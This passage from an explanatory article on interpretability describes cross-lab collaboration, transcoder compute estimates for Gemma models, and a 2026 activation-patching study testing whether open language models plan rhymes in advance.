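Google DeepMind is connected to this work mainly through its staff and its open models. Conmy, Kramár, Nanda and Rohin Shah, who had all worked there on interpretability, commented on a draft of Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing*, as did Leo Gao and Dan Mossing of OpenAI. Eight months later, Gao's team thanked Nanda and several Anthropic researchers, including Joshua Batson, Jack Lindsey and Chris Olah, for feedback on the sparse transformers. Researchers at the three competing laboratories were reading one another's drafts, so it is unlikely that a laboratory avoided a method because its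 staff hadn't heard of it.

Outside researchers can also run patching experiments on Google's Gemma models. Anthropic used these models to estimate how much computing time other groups would need to apply its method. Training a transcoder with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take roughly 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor, and training one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 hours. In 2026, the most striking result in an outside test of one of Anthropic's claims came from a Gemma model.

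### Testing for planned rhymes

Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes in advance. Features for possible rhyming words are active at the line break, before the model writes the second line of a couplet. Researchers outside Anthropic can't patch Claude, so Ma and Rui of Stanford University looked for the same behaviour in 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families (*Where's the Plan?*, 2026).

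Their prompts contained the first line of a couplet, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright". A model might continue with "and hoped that dawn would end the night". They then ran the model on the same line ending in "fear", saved an activation, and copied it into the "fright" run. If the second line now rhymed with "fear", the activation at that position had influenced the choice of rhyme. One patched model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear". They tried the patch at the last word and at the line break, using five pairs of prompts and 20 samples for each.

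In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme much better from the activation at the line break than from the activation at the next position. This evidence alone would have misleadingly suggested that all three models planned ahead. The table shows how often the second line took the new rhyme when Ma and Rui patched every layer at one position.

| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
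|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 85% | 67% |

Only the largest Gemma model used the information at the line break. In the other 13 models, patches there produced the new rhyme at most 7% of the time. These models apparently get the rhyme directly from "fright" when they generate the rhyming word, even though some of them also hold information about the rhyme at the line break.

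Patching one layer at a time showed where the change happens in Gemma. Patches to the last word worked in the early layers and lost most of their effect around layer 30. Patches to the line break became effective at about the same depth and reached 63% at layer 33. In two controls, replacing the last word's activation with zeros or with an activation from an unrelated sentence about the weather had almost no effect.

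To find what moves the information, Ma and Rui patched single attention heads at the line break and saw no measurable effect. They then ranked the heads by how strongly they attend from the line break to the last word. Patching the top three together still did almost nothing, but patching the top five produced the new rhyme 46% of the time. For a stricter test, they used a form of path patching:

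1. Run the original prompt with only the activation at the last word replaced, and save the outputs of the five heads at the line break.
2. Run the original prompt again and insert just those five outputs.

This produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, about 90% of the rate from replacing the whole activation at the best layer. Randomly chosen heads had no effect, and neither did MLPs. Testing one head at a time would have missed the mechanism.

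The result shows that the behaviour exists in at least one model other than Claude and that size alone does not produce it, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as the Gemma one. It neither confirms nor refutes what Anthropic found in Claude. A separate 2026 steering study by Maar, Paperno, McDougall and Nanda also found that most open models with up to 30 billion parameters keep the relevant information at the last word. Callum McDougall had earlier worked on Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing*, so at least one of the people involved brought the question from that project to the later study.

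Ma and Rui chose patching partly because it doesn't require a transcoder, which they say takes almost as much compute as training a second model. Anthropic's estimates for the Gemma models suggest that this is an exaggeration, but patching a few pairs of prompts still takes much less compute. Ma and Rui could do without a transcoder because Anthropic had already used features to identify where a plan might be, and patching could then test that place in many models.

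The study's main weakness is that it used only five pairs of prompts. The 63% figure has a 95% confidence interval from 48% to 78%, and rates for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. Ma and Rui add that the activation at the line break might influence the rhyme only when someone inserts it, without the model relying on it in normal use. Makelov's team had raised the same possibility about patches found by DAS. Ma and Rui suggest causal scrubbing as one way to settle the question.
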